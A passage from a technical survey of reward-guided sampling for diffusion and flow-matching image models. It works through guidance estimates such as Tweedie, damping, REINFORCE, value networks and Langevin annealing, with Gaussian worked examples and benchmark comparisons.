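For a sampler that adds noise with variance g² per unit of time, the transform adds g²∇V_t to the drift and leaves the noise unchanged. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the continuous version and derive the matching deterministic sampler.

### Dependence between starting noise and final sample

Multiplying the transformed steps along a whole path from x_T to x_0 cancels every intermediate soft value. Relative to the base sampler, the probability of the path changes by the factor

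exp(λ r(x_0)) / exp(V_T(x_T)).

The target requires the weight exp(λ r(x_0))/Z. The two weights agree if V_T equals log Z at every starting point, which holds when the starting noise and the final sample are independent. Otherwise, each starting point has its own normalising constant, as the derivation in *Discrete Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows. The reward then shifts probability among the outputs reachable from a given start, but does not change how common each start is. If half of the starting points led only to cats and half only to dogs, a reward for dogs would leave the proportions of cats and dogs unchanged.

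In *Adjoint Matching*, a paper on fine-tuning generative models, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) call this the initial value function bias. They point out that the reward has no effect with a deterministic sampler, where each starting point leads to exactly one output. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that this is the usual case for flow-matching models.

In the Gaussian example, any dependence of the output on the starting point leaves the mean short of the target and the variance too large. Suppose the sampler draws its starting points at the halfway noise level from the base marginal, N(0,1). From a start x_T, the base outputs follow N(0.71 x_T, 0.5). Tilting them separately for each start gives N(1 + 0.47 x_T, 0.33), and averaging over the starts gives N(1, 0.56), compared with the target N(1.5, 0.5). Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the general formula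 for a normal base and a reward of this shape.

One remedy is to draw the starting points from the tilted marginal, p_T(x) exp(V_T(x))/Z. In the example, this marginal is N(1.06, 0.75), and starting from it gives exactly N(1.5, 0.5). But for an image model, drawing the starting points this way means sampling from another tilted distribution, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that earlier work trained an auxiliary model to do so.

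Their own remedy is to remove the dependence by adding more noise during sampling. Many samplers pass through the same noised marginals while adding different amounts of fresh noise, and with enough of it the sample forgets where it started. On the straight path x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t z, the schedule they derive is

g² = 2t/(1 − t),

which is infinite at pure noise and falls to zero at the clean end. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) identifies it as the ordinary time reversal of the noising process. The original 2020 diffusion sampler therefore has the property already, up to the small amount of signal that remains at its highest noise level. Flow-matching models, which usually run without fresh noise, do not. Dandapanthula and Boffi add that the infinite noise makes the schedule numerically unstable near the start, so practitioners often use less noise and accept some bias.

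A deterministic sampler can still produce p* if the expectation in the soft value V_t is taken over all the clean samples that could have produced a given noisy sample, not just the single output the sampler would reach from it. Then ∇ log p_t + ∇V_t is the true score of p*_t, and any standard sampler can use it.

### Linear rewards

For one class of rewards, the exact term needs nothing beyond the base score. Let the reward be linear, r(x) = ⟨v, x⟩, the sum of the products of the coordinates of v and x, with λ absorbed into v. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that

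∇ log p*_t(x) = v/a_t + ∇ log p_t(x + (σ_t²/a_t) v).

The tilted score is the base score at a shifted point plus a constant vector. To prove this, start from the integral for the noised tilted density, leaving out constants:

p*_t(x) ∝ ∫ p(x_0) exp(⟨v, x_0⟩ − ‖x − a_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²)) dx_0.

Write w for x − a_t x_0, so that ⟨v, x_0⟩ = ⟨v, x⟩/a_t − ⟨v, w⟩/a_t. The part of the exponent that contains w is then −(‖w‖² + 2(σ_t²/a_t)⟨v, w⟩)/(2σ_t²). Completing the square turns this into

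−‖w + (σ_t²/a_t) v‖²/(2σ_t²) + σ_t²‖v‖²/(2a_t²).

The last term is the same for every x and x_0. The squared term is the exponent of the original Gaussian noise density, with x replaced by x + (σ_t²/a_t) v. Integrating over x_0 therefore gives

p*_t(x) ∝ exp(⟨v, x⟩/a_t) p_t(x + (σ_t²/a_t) v),

and the gradient of its logarithm is the formula above. With base N(0,1), v = 1 and the halfway noise level, the constant is 1.41 and the shift is 0.71. The tilted score is 1.41 − (x + 0.71) = 0.71 − x, which is the score of N(0.71, 1). This is what noise does to N(1,1), the correct tilted distribution.

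The sampler is an ordinary diffusion sampler, except that it evaluates the base score at the shifted point instead of at x and adds v/a_t. Each step still takes one call to the network and no differentiation through it. Moitra and colleagues prove that if the base model's outputs lie in a bounded region and its scores are exact, the sampler's output distribution comes within any chosen error ε of the target in Wasserstein distance, which is small if moving samples a short way turns one distribution into the other. The running time is polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε and the size of the region. They believe earlier work had missed this result, and they use it to sample from certain quadratic tilts.

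The effect of score errors on the method is an open question, and it could be large at high noise. When noise makes up 99% of the variance, a_t is 0.1 and the shift is 9.9v. With base N(0,1) and v = 1, the network has to give the score about ten standard deviations from the centre, where it had no training data. The sampler then adds a constant of 10 to a score of −(x + 9.9) to get 0.1 − x. A 2% error in the network's output would be about 0.2, which is larger than the guidance term of 0.1.

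Some rewards used in practice are linear in the pixels. Dandapanthula and Boffi, for example, steer FLUX.1 with a "blueness" reward, the average of the blue channel minus the averages of red and green. But FLUX.1 runs its diffusion in a compressed space and converts the result to pixels with a nonlinear decoder, so the reward is not linear in the variables the sampler moves.

### Classifier guidance

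For sampling outputs with a given label y, where r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0) and λ = 1, the soft value becomes

V_t(x) = log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t = x] = log p(y | x_t = x).

This is the log-probability of the label given the noisy sample, and a classifier can learn it from noised images paired with the labels of the clean originals. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of the classifier's log-probability to the base score. Training on noised images makes the classifier estimate the intractable average directly, which training only on clean images would not do.

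Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced, dispenses with the separate classifier. During training, the label is replaced at random by an empty one, so a single network learns both the conditional score ∇ log p_t(x | y) and the unconditional score ∇ log p_t(x). By Bayes' rule, their difference is ∇ log p(y | x_t = x). The sampler multiplies this difference by a scale w:

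∇ log p_t(x) + w (∇ log p_t(x | y) − ∇ log p_t(x)).

At w = 1 this is the conditional score, and sampling is exact apart from the usual errors. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) reports that in practice users raise w well above 1 because ordinary conditional samples tend to be incoherent and stray from the prompt.

It is tempting to read w as the strength λ of a tilt towards the label. At noise level zero this is correct, since the guided score is then the score of p(x) p(y | x)^w. At higher noise levels, the guided score raises the average label probability to the power w, whereas the exact tilt averages the probabilities after raising each to that power:

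guided: (E[p(y | x_0) | x_t])^w, exact: E[p(y | x_0)^w | x_t].

Suppose every clean image that could have produced one noisy image has label probability 0.5, while half of those that could have produced another have probability 1 and half have probability 0. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so classifier-free guidance at w = 3 assigns both noisy images a factor of 0.5³ = 0.125. The exact factors, which average the cubed probabilities, are 0.125 and 0.5. The guided score therefore does not account for the second image's good chance of becoming a clear example of the label.

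Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, derive the missing term. It is the gradient of

log (E[p(y | x_0)^w | x_t] / (E[p(y | x_0) | x_t])^w),

which is w − 1 times a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. It measures how much knowing the label changes the distribution of clean images behind the noisy one. Its gradient shrinks in proportion to σ_t² as the noise goes to zero, so the error arises mainly at medium and high noise, where the term would keep samples from crowding together. They also show, with a normal distribution, that the guided scores at different noise levels need not come from adding noise to any single clean distribution.

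Samplers that agree without guidance can therefore disagree with it. Bradley and Nakkiran solve a case in which y is a number drawn from N(0,1) and the data given y follow N(y,1). For y = 0, all the distributions are normal with mean zero and differ only in variance:

| Scale w | Exact tilt | Guided sampler with fresh noise | Guided deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
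| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both guided samplers produce too little variety. At large w, the variance is about half the correct value if the sampler adds fresh noise, and shrinks exponentially if it doesn't.

With several modes, guidance also distorts the shape of the distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for a deterministic sampler when the conditional distribution is a mixture of normals and the unconditional one is a single normal at its centre. Guidance multiplies each mode's distance from the centre by w, but it also pulls samples towards the output the sampler produces from zero starting noise. For example, if the modes are at −3 and 3 with variance 1, and w = 3, the exact tilt has modes at −9 and 9, again with variance 1. Under the formula, half of the positive samples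 fall below 8.1 and about a sixth fall below 6.7, whereas under the exact tilt only about 1% of positive samples fall below 6.7.

*Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) measures how far classifier-free guidance falls short of the optimal tradeoff in image models. At each noise level, the sampler follows the score of a particular distribution. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the ordinary conditional distribution gives the label a higher average log-probability. The sampler never reaches this distribution, because it carries its samples over from one noise level to the next. Across several widely used models, including DiT-XL/2 and FLUX.2, standard classifier-free guidance gained less alignment with the label or prompt than the optimum for the same divergence. Some modified guidance rules did better than the standard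 one.

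## Estimating the guidance term with a frozen model

A sampler can obtain the exact guidance term ∇V_t when the reward is linear or the target is a class label. For most other rewards, it has to estimate the term from the base model's score, a few samples and the reward. The simplest estimate replaces all the clean samples that a noisy sample might become with a single predicted one.

### The reward gradient at the predicted clean sample

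Tweedie's formula turns one call to the base network into the average clean sample behind a noisy one, x̂_0(x) = E[x_0 | x_t = x]. The Tweedie estimate of the guidance term is the gradient of the reward at this prediction, taken with respect to the noisy sample:

∇V_t(x) ≈ λ ∇ₓ r(x̂_0(x)) = λ Jᵀ ∇r(x̂_0),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of x̂_0 with respect to x. Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced this estimate in 2023 as diffusion posterior sampling. They wanted to reconstruct images from blurred or incomplete measurements, so their reward was the log-likelihood of the measurement. Universal guidance, by Arpit Bansal and colleagues, uses the same gradient for other differentiable rewards. FreeDoM repeats the guided step several times within a range of noise levels.

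The estimate takes a lot of time and memory to compute because of J. Most image models run diffusion in a compressed space, so the gradient must pass back through the reward network, the decoder and the whole base network at every step. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured both on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older text-to-image model with 0.9 billion parameters. Generating four images took 7.1 seconds and 8.9 GiB of memory without guidance, and 58.4 seconds and 28.2 GiB with universal guidance.

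In the Gaussian example, the base is N(0,1), the reward is −(x − 3)²/2, λ = 1, and signal and noise each have variance 0.5. The predicted clean sample is x/√2, so the Tweedie estimate is (3 − x/√2)/√2. At x = 0 this is 2.12, while the exact term is 1.41. The estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 because it leaves out the clean sample's variance given x, which is 0.5.

Over a full sampling run from pure noise, the error moves the mean too far and leaves too little spread. The correct distribution is N(1.5, 0.5), but a sampler that adds fresh noise produces N(1.90, 0.43) and a deterministic sampler produces N(2.17, 0.37).

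The Tweedie estimate makes two approximations. It replaces the soft value with λ times the expected reward, and then replaces the expected reward with the reward of the expected sample. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, examines the second by writing the gradient of the expected reward as a covariance:

∇ E[r(x_0) | x_t = x] = (a_t/σ_t²) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t = x).

This gradient points in the direction along which the possible clean samples covary positively with their rewards. The Tweedie estimate is λ times the same covariance, but with r replaced by its linear approximation at x̂_0, so it misses any curvature of the reward across the clean samples that could have produced x.

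In the Gaussian example, the covariance is 1.5 and a_t/σ_t² is √2, so their product is again 2.12. The second approximation adds no error there, and all the error comes from ignoring the exponential in the soft value. With images, both approximations introduce error. A very noisy image could become many different pictures, and their average is a blur unlike anything the reward network saw in training. When Kim measured the effect of single guided steps on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, steps at high noise raised HPSv2, a reward trained on human preferences, less than half as much as steps at low noise. Even at low noise, the gradient of a reward network can act as an adversarial perturbation, raising the reward without improving the picture.

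### Averaging over several clean samples

A closer estimate draws k clean samples that the base model could reach from x and averages their exponentiated rewards:

V_t(x) ≈ log [ (1/k) Σ exp(λ r(x_0⁽ⁱ⁾)) ].

The gradient of the estimate is a weighted average of the k reward gradients, each backpropagated to x, with weights proportional to exp(λ r(x_0⁽ⁱ⁾)). As k grows, this gradient converges to the exact guidance term.

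Drawing the samples is difficult because running the ordinary sampler to the end k times at every step would take far more compute, and differentiating through those runs would take even more. GLASS flows, which Peter Holderrieth and colleagues published in 2026, replace the noisy run with a deterministic one that is easier to differentiate. An inner sampler starts from fresh noise and moves towards a clean sample while the outer sample x_t stays fixed. At each inner step, the inner and outer samples are two noisy versions of the same clean sample, and together they carry as much information as one less noisy version. On the straight path x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tz, the ratio of signal to noise is (1 − t)/t, and the squares of the two ratios add. Two versions at t = 0.5 each have ratio 1, so together they have ratio √2, the same as a single version at t = 0.41. The frozen base network can already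 predict a clean sample from that single version, so GLASS flows require no training.

Diamond maps and Meta Flow Maps, both from 2026, do require training. Each is a lookahead network that learns to jump from a noisy sample to a random clean one in one or a few steps. Developers train it once per base model without using a reward, so the same network works for every reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi used a Diamond map with FLUX.1 and applied guidance at five of its 28 steps. Generating an image took 7 to 15 seconds without guidance, 11 to 23 with one lookahead sample per guided step, and 37 to 76 with eight.

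The estimate is biased for any finite k because the average of the exponentials is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is not. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that taking more, smaller sampling steps averages out the random error of the individual estimates over the run but does not remove the bias.

### The bias of one-sample guidance

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the exact effect of this bias for a normal base distribution and the reward r(x) = −‖x − a‖², which is twice as steep as the reward in the running example. The reward gradient is linear in the clean sample, so in this case the one-sample estimate equals the Tweedie estimate on average, and their result applies to both.

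Take a direction in which the base has variance c. A deterministic sampler, started from pure noise, produces a normal distribution with the following mean and variance in that direction:

| | Exact tilt | One-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved from the base mean, as a fraction of the distance to a | 2λc/(1 + 2λc) | √(πλc) exp(−λc) erfi(√(λc)) |
| Variance | c/(1 + 2λc) | c exp(−2λc) |

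Here erfi(y) is (2/√π) times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to y. As λ grows, the true variance falls in proportion to 1/λ, but the variance under one-sample guidance falls exponentially. At λc = 5, the correct factor is 1/11 and the one-sample factor is 0.000045.

The mean even moves past the peak of the reward once λc exceeds about 0.854. In one test, the base variance is 0.5, the peak is 2.5 units from the base mean, and λ = 3. The exact tilt has mean 1.875 and variance 0.125. According to the formulas, one-sample guidance gives mean 3.07 and variance 0.025, so nearly all the outputs are on the far side of the peak. At high noise, the guidance pushes the noisy sample until its predicted clean sample is near the peak. As the noise falls, the base model carries the prediction further out, and the guidance does not pull it all the way back before the run ends.

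Lowering λ cannot correct both errors at once. In the running example, λ = 0.69 gives the deterministic sampler the correct variance of 0.5, but its mean is 1.66 instead of 1.5. A sampler that adds too little noise to remove the influence of its starting point makes the opposite errors, shifting the mean too little and leaving too much spread. Some of the errors then cancel, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no practical noise schedule of this kind gives the exact tilt.

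Drawing more samples helps slowly. With k samples, the outputs differ from those of one-sample guidance by at most a constant times √(log k) in Wasserstein-∞ distance. This is the furthest any sample has to move when one distribution is turned into the other in the way that makes the largest move as small as possible. In the proof, each clean sample is written as its mean plus Gaussian noise. Going from one sample to k changes the estimate only through a weighted average of the k noise draws. In any given direction, that average cannot exceed the largest draw, whose expected value is at most √(2 log k). Going from 8 to 64 samples takes eight times as much computation but raises the bound by only 41%. The constant depends on λ and the base covariance but not on the dimension. Where the required correction is small, a few samples may be enough. In the running example at x = 0, a second sample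 reduces the average estimate from 2.12 to 1.88, about a third of the way to the exact 1.41.

Flow map reward guidance, a related method by Jerry Huang and colleagues, has a similar flaw. It evaluates the reward at the single clean output that the deterministic sampler would reach from x. According to Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas, the mean of its outputs never overshoots the peak, but their variance also shrinks exponentially. In the running example, the outputs follow N(2.38, 0.04).

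### Reward damping

For a normal base with the same variance c in every direction, the one-sample estimate is too strong by a known factor at each noise level. Dividing it out gives the damping schedule that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose:

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λc_t), with c_t = cσ_t²/(σ_t² + a_t²c).

The quantity c_t is the variance of the clean sample given the noisy one. It falls from c at pure noise to zero at the clean end, so guidance starts weak and finishes at full strength. In the running example, where the reward is half as steep, the divisor is 1 + λc_t. At the halfway noise level the divisor is 1.5, which reduces 2.12 to 1.41. With this schedule, the sampler produces the exact tilt using a single clean sample per step.

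The proof assumes a normal base with equal variance in every direction, a quadratic reward, exact scores, and infinitely small steps. If the variance differs between directions, each direction needs its own divisor, which a single λ_t cannot provide. The distribution of images given a noisy image is not normal, and its variance is unknown, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tune √c. They also tried mixtures of normal distributions and a reward with two peaks, both in two dimensions. In scatter plots, damping restores a realistic spread in the mixtures but only partly corrects the result for the two-peaked reward. Damping also leaves the sampler unable to choose between well-separated modes.

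The main tests use FLUX.1 at 512 by 512 pixels with three rewards: the brightness of a circle at the top right relative to the rest of the picture, the excess of blue over red and green, and ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences. There were four images per setting, and Dandapanthula and Boffi show pictures but report no average scores for these tests. With the circle reward, undamped guidance removed a welder from the scene. With the blue reward, it lost the artist and candles that one prompt asked for and washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With ImageReward, it left out an archaeologist's brush and did not show a scene in two halves as instructed. Damped guidance followed both of these prompts, and it also kept the welder, the artist, the candlelight and the orange fur.

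The damped pictures look better, but weaker guidance alone might explain part of the improvement. Most of the damped runs used λ = 100 and √c = 0.1, which makes λ_t about 33 at high noise and no more than 37 until t falls below 0.2. In four of the six comparisons, even the weakest undamped run had λ = 50. The experiments also rescale every guidance vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength, so λ = 100 does not have the same meaning as in p*.

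One other FLUX.1 test does have numerical results. The prompt was for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward was based on asking a vision-language model whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Over 20 images per method, the average probability of a yes was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with one-sample guidance, 0.78 with eight samples and 0.83 with damping. One-sample guidance therefore lowered the probability it was meant to raise. The gain from damping over no guidance is within the margin of error.

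### Estimates from reward values alone

The methods so far need ∇r, which docking programs do not supply. But the exact guidance term equals a_t/σ_t² times the difference between the reward-weighted prediction of the clean sample and the base model's prediction, and this difference depends on the reward only through its values. A sampler can draw k clean samples, average them with weights proportional to exp(λ r), subtract the prediction given by Tweedie's formula, and multiply the result by a_t/σ_t². This is known as a REINFORCE estimate in machine learning.

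The REINFORCE estimate is also biased. With k = 1, the single weight is 1 whatever the reward, so the estimate averages zero and gives no guidance. In the running example at x = 0, the average rises to 0.48 with two samples and approaches 1.41 from below as k grows, whereas the gradient-based estimate starts too high. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the REINFORCE estimate can be badly biased even where the gradient-based one is exact. Its example is a normal base with reward r(x) = x. Every clean sample then has the same reward gradient, so the gradient-based estimate needs only one sample, but the REINFORCE estimate still needs many.

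Their own method avoids the bias by aiming at a different quantity. It multiplies each difference x_0⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̂_0 by λ r(x_0⁽ⁱ⁾) instead of a normalised exponential weight:

(a_t/σ_t²) (λ/k) Σ r(x_0⁽ⁱ⁾) (x_0⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̂_0).

The estimate involves no ratio or logarithm, so its expected value is exactly λ∇E[r(x_0) | x_t = x] for any k. Takakura and colleagues show that, for a short interval of guidance followed by ordinary sampling, this is the direction that most increases the expected reward minus the KL penalty. But guidance continues over many intervals, and following the best direction for each one does not produce the reward-tilted distribution. In the running example, the method gives an unbiased estimate of 2.12, so it would overshoot as the Tweedie estimate does. However, it needs no reward gradient, and it extends to goals that no reward on single outputs can express, such as the diversity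 of a batch.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, apply the REINFORCE idea to one sampling step at a time. Their method, DOIT, relies on the fact that the current sample x affects the final output only through the mean of the next Gaussian step. At each noise level it works as follows:

1. Draw M candidates for the next, slightly less noisy sample.
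2. Predict a clean sample from each candidate and evaluate its reward.
3. Average the noise that produced the candidates, weighting each by exp(λ r), and shift the actual step in that direction.

Running the sampler to the end from every candidate would be very slow, so the practical version of DOIT predicts the clean samples with Tweedie's formula, reusing the score already computed at x. This requires M reward evaluations but no extra calls to the base network. Because the M predictions share one score, they differ only by the added noise. The method in effect tests how small random changes to one predicted image affect its reward, so, like the Tweedie estimate, it ignores most of the uncertainty about the final image.

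Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using a network's predicted aesthetic rating as the reward. The average score rose from 6.37 to 6.73 with the shortcut and to 6.71 with full simulation. Excluding reward evaluation, generating an image took 1.3 seconds without guidance, 1.7 with the shortcut and 39.6 with full simulation. They also tested DOIT on nine simulated robot-locomotion tasks, where the base model generates actions and the reward is a learned estimate of future success. DOIT averaged 87.6 points, compared with 82.1 for a gradient-guidance method.

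They prove that, with M candidates, the squared error of the full-simulation estimate shrinks at least as fast as M^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, in any dimension. This is slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many candidates. The proof also assumes that high-reward outputs are not too rare under the base model. If only one output in a million has a high reward, a few dozen candidates will almost always miss it.

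The LiDAR method of Kim and colleagues draws its clean samples once, before guided sampling starts. A fast, rough sampler generates n images from the prompt, and the reward network rates them. From then on, these n images stand in for the whole base distribution in the formula for the guidance term. With a_t = 1, each image x_i has two weights at noise level t:

u_i ∝ exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2σ_t²)), u*_i ∝ u_i exp(λ r(x_i)),

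and the guidance term is Σ(u*_i − u_i) x_i/σ_t². The first weight measures how likely x_i is to have produced the noisy sample x, and the second also takes the reward into account. Suppose there are two images, both equally close to x, with λ = 1 and rewards that differ by 1. The weights u are 0.5 and 0.5, the weights u* are 0.73 and 0.27, and the guidance points from the worse image towards the better one.

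Each guided step then requires only distances and averages, with no back-propagation or further calls to the reward, and one set of rated images can serve many outputs from the same prompt. The estimate would be exact with infinitely many images from the base model itself, but it is crude with 50 images in a space of many thousands of dimensions. At low noise, the nearest image gets almost all the weight regardless of reward, unless λ is very large. Kim and colleagues use λ = 5,000, so a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies a weight by e⁵⁰. In practice, LiDAR therefore steers towards the best of the rough images, while the base model supplies the detail. Even three images from a three-step sampler raised the average ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 0.00 to 0.11, with a 5% increase in time.

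### Trained value networks

REINFORCE, DOIT, LiDAR and Steepest Guidance require no training. A value network, by contrast, is trained to predict the clean sample's reward from a noisy sample and its noise level, so guidance needs only the network's gradient. A classifier trained on noised images is a special case where the reward is the log-probability of a label, but its output is the exact soft value rather than a prediction of the reward.

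The stitched value model consists of the first layers of the frozen base network joined to the later layers of the reward network, and it is trained on noised images. It must be retrained for each reward, but no gradient passes through the decoder or the rest of the base network. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Kim measured 17.8 seconds per image with the stitched model and 54.5 with the Tweedie estimate, on the same hardware.

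The network's estimate has two sources of error. First, training with squared error teaches it the expected reward, not the soft value. Second, the training images come from a public data set, with an empty prompt. The second error hardly matters at low noise, because the noisy image already determines most of the clean one. At high noise, the network predicts the average reward over the data set, but the guidance term depends on the images that the base model would generate for the user's prompt.

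Kim's method, VaLoP, exploits the greater accuracy at low noise. It takes one deterministic step from noise level t to a lower level s, evaluates the value network there, and carries the gradient g back to the current sample:

(s/t) g + (1 − s/t) Jᵀg.

At s = t this is the ordinary gradient of the value network. At s = 0, where the value network should agree with the reward, it is the Tweedie estimate. Kim uses s = 0.6t. The results were worse at both extremes, as one would expect if the value network is unreliable at high noise and the single step is unreliable over long distances. Computing Jᵀg requires back-propagating through the base network again, which raises the time to 30.4 seconds. VaLoP-Fast replaces that calculation with a small extra network, trained once per base model and reused for all rewards, and takes 15.4 seconds.

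### Shortening the backward pass

*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) still needs a differentiable reward but trains nothing and avoids most of the back-propagation. It changes the logits in a late attention layer of the base network, which determine how much each image patch draws on each other patch. It computes the gradient of the predicted clean image's reward with respect to these logits, then changes them to lower the reward. Running the last few layers again gives a worse prediction, and the sampler moves away from it, just as classifier-free guidance moves away from the unconditional prediction.

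In FLUX.2-klein-4B, a small text-to-image model from 2026 that generates an image in four steps, the gradient passes through only the last 4 of 25 blocks. This makes the backward pass through the base network about six times faster than for the Tweedie estimate, and the whole process 30 to 40% faster. Jeon and Kim prove that a small enough change to the logits raises the reward of the predicted clean image. The proof does not connect the size or direction of this change to ∇V_t, so RadAG can increase the reward but is not guaranteed to sample from p*.

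NoiseTilt, another 2026 method, rescales the reward gradient to resemble ordinary noise, then adds it through the random noise of each step. It back-propagates through the entire base network, and in Jeon and Kim's tests it took longer than using the plain Tweedie estimate. With PickScore, another human-preference reward, the average score over 5,000 captions was 22.89 without guidance, 23.03 with diffusion posterior sampling, 24.21 with FreeDoM, 24.95 with NoiseTilt and 25.29 with RadAG.

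### Benchmarks

The table compares one result for each of four 2026 methods. "Tweedie" refers to universal guidance in the LiDAR row and to diffusion posterior sampling in the VaLoP-Fast and RadAG rows. Times are in seconds per image and comparable only within a row, because the hardware, image sizes and numbers of steps differ between rows. The times for DOIT exclude reward evaluation.

| Method | Base model | Reward | Score: unguided | Score: Tweedie | Score: method | Time: unguided / Tweedie / method |
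|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOIT | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Aesthetic score | 6.37 | – | 6.73 | 1.3 / – / 1.7 |
| LiDAR, 50 images | SDXL | ImageReward | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 10.5 / 83.6 / 24.5 |
| VaLoP-Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2 | 0.286 | 0.361 | 0.387 | – / 54.5 / 15.4 |
| RadAG | FLUX.2-klein-4B | PickScore | 22.89 | 23.03 | 25.29 | 0.6 / – / 1.9 |

In every available comparison, the newer method reaches a higher reward than the Tweedie estimate in less time. Some gains also carry over to measures the sampler did not optimise. One such measure, GenEval, checks whether a picture matches the objects, counts and colours in the prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, universal guidance with ImageReward lowered the GenEval score from 0.43 to 0.36, while LiDAR raised it to 0.48. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2, the score was 0.69 without guidance, 0.65 with the stitched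 value model and 0.70 with VaLoP-Fast.

These scores cannot show which method comes closest to p*, because all four methods have strength settings that their developers tuned for good results. DOIT multiplies its estimated guidance term by 6 in the comparison of its two versions, and VaLoP-Fast rescales its gradient to a length set by a separate formula. Even without such tuning, a high average reward is weak evidence of closeness to p*. In the Gaussian example, the one-sample estimate has an average reward of −0.53, higher than the exact tilt's −1.38.

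## Langevin steps across noise levels

A guided diffusion sampler draws from p* only if it uses the exact guidance term ∇V_t. Each step is meant to move samples from one noised marginal to the next, so an error at one noise level persists at all later ones. Langevin steps avoid this problem because they pull samples towards a fixed distribution wherever they start. A sampler built from them can use any series of intermediate targets, as long as the last one is p* and the targets change slowly enough for the samples to follow.

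In the Gaussian example with reward −(x − 3)²/2, p* is N(1.5, 0.5). On a schedule with a_t² + σ_t² = 1, the noised base distribution is N(0, 1) at every level. Adding the reward gradient at the noisy point, 3 − x, to the base score gives the score of p*, so Langevin steps at any noise level lead to p*. A guided diffusion sampler that adds the same gradient ends at N(2, 0.33).

Langevin steps at noise level zero would have been enough here. Higher noise levels help when the target has separate modes. With the base ½N(−4,1) + ½N(4,1) and the reward x/8, a walk at noise level zero takes about 2,000 units of time to cross from the left mode to the right. When signal and noise are weighted equally, the modes are 2.8 from the centre instead of 4, and the crossing takes about 60 units. The learned score is also more reliable at this higher noise level.

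### Annealed Langevin dynamics

Let the guide f_t be any smooth function of the noisy sample that equals λ r at noise level zero. The intermediate target at level t is

π_t(x) ∝ p_t(x) exp(f_t(x)),

and its score is ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇f_t(x). The guide can be the reward of the noisy sample itself, λ r(x), or the reward of the predicted clean sample, λ r(x̂_0(x)). If it is the soft value V_t, the intermediate targets are the noised versions of p*. Annealed Langevin dynamics then works as follows:

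1. Draw x from the Gaussian at the highest noise level.
2. At the current level t, take N Langevin steps, x ← x + η_t (∇ log p_t(x) + ∇f_t(x)) + √(2η_t) z.
3. Lower the noise level slightly, keep x, and go back to step 2 until the noise is gone.

Song and Ermon generated images this way in 2019, without a guide. Each time the noise level drops, the samples are a little too noisy for the new target, and the Langevin steps have to correct that as well. In predictor–corrector sampling, a diffusion step (the predictor) removes this excess noise as it takes the sample to the next level, and a few Langevin steps (the corrector) then bring the sample closer to that level's target. Lam and colleagues tested this combination by inserting a Langevin step after each deterministic diffusion step.

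Some guidance methods already contain Langevin steps under another name. FreeDoM, for instance, repeats its guided step by adding noise back to the sample and denoising again. On the simple schedule, a deterministic step from level t to t − h adds (h/2)∇ log p_t(x), and returning to level t adds noise of variance h. Together they give

x ← x + (h/2) ∇ log p_t(x) + √h z,

which is a Langevin step of size h/2. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, prove that guidance with such repetition becomes annealed Langevin dynamics as the steps shrink. They also explain why repetition helps. Sampling from p* means making KL(q‖p) − λ E_q[r] as small as possible, where q is the sampler's distribution. Gradient steps on the reward alone reduce only the part with r, and can carry samples away from realistic outputs. The denoising and renoising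 reduces KL(q‖p), which pulls them back. For the final target to be p* at a given λ, however, the reward gradient has to have the right size relative to the Langevin step. Zhang and colleagues tune the guidance strength for performance, so their samplers have no fixed λ.

### Slowing the clock

How slowly the sampler must move is the subject of Nitanda, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics*. Their sampler, SALD, does not stop at each noise level. It takes Langevin steps continuously while the level falls S times more slowly than the original schedule:

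dX = ∇ log π_t(X) dτ + √2 dB, with t = T − τ/S.

The slowdown S determines the cost, since a run takes S times as long.

Suppose the base is N(4,1), there is no reward, and the schedule is a_t = exp(−t/2) with a_t² + σ_t² = 1. The target's mean then rises from 0 to 4 as the noise falls, and the samples lag behind it. Their final mean is 4S/(S + 0.5), which is 2.67 at S = 1, 3.81 at S = 10 and 3.98 at S = 100.

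The general bound comes from following KL(q‖π_t) over time. If the target stood still, the divergence would fall at the rate E_q‖∇ log(q/π_t)‖², as in ordinary Langevin dynamics. The motion of the target works against this. Let b_t be the velocity field that carries probability along the original path with the least effort. At slowdown S the velocity is b_t/S, and

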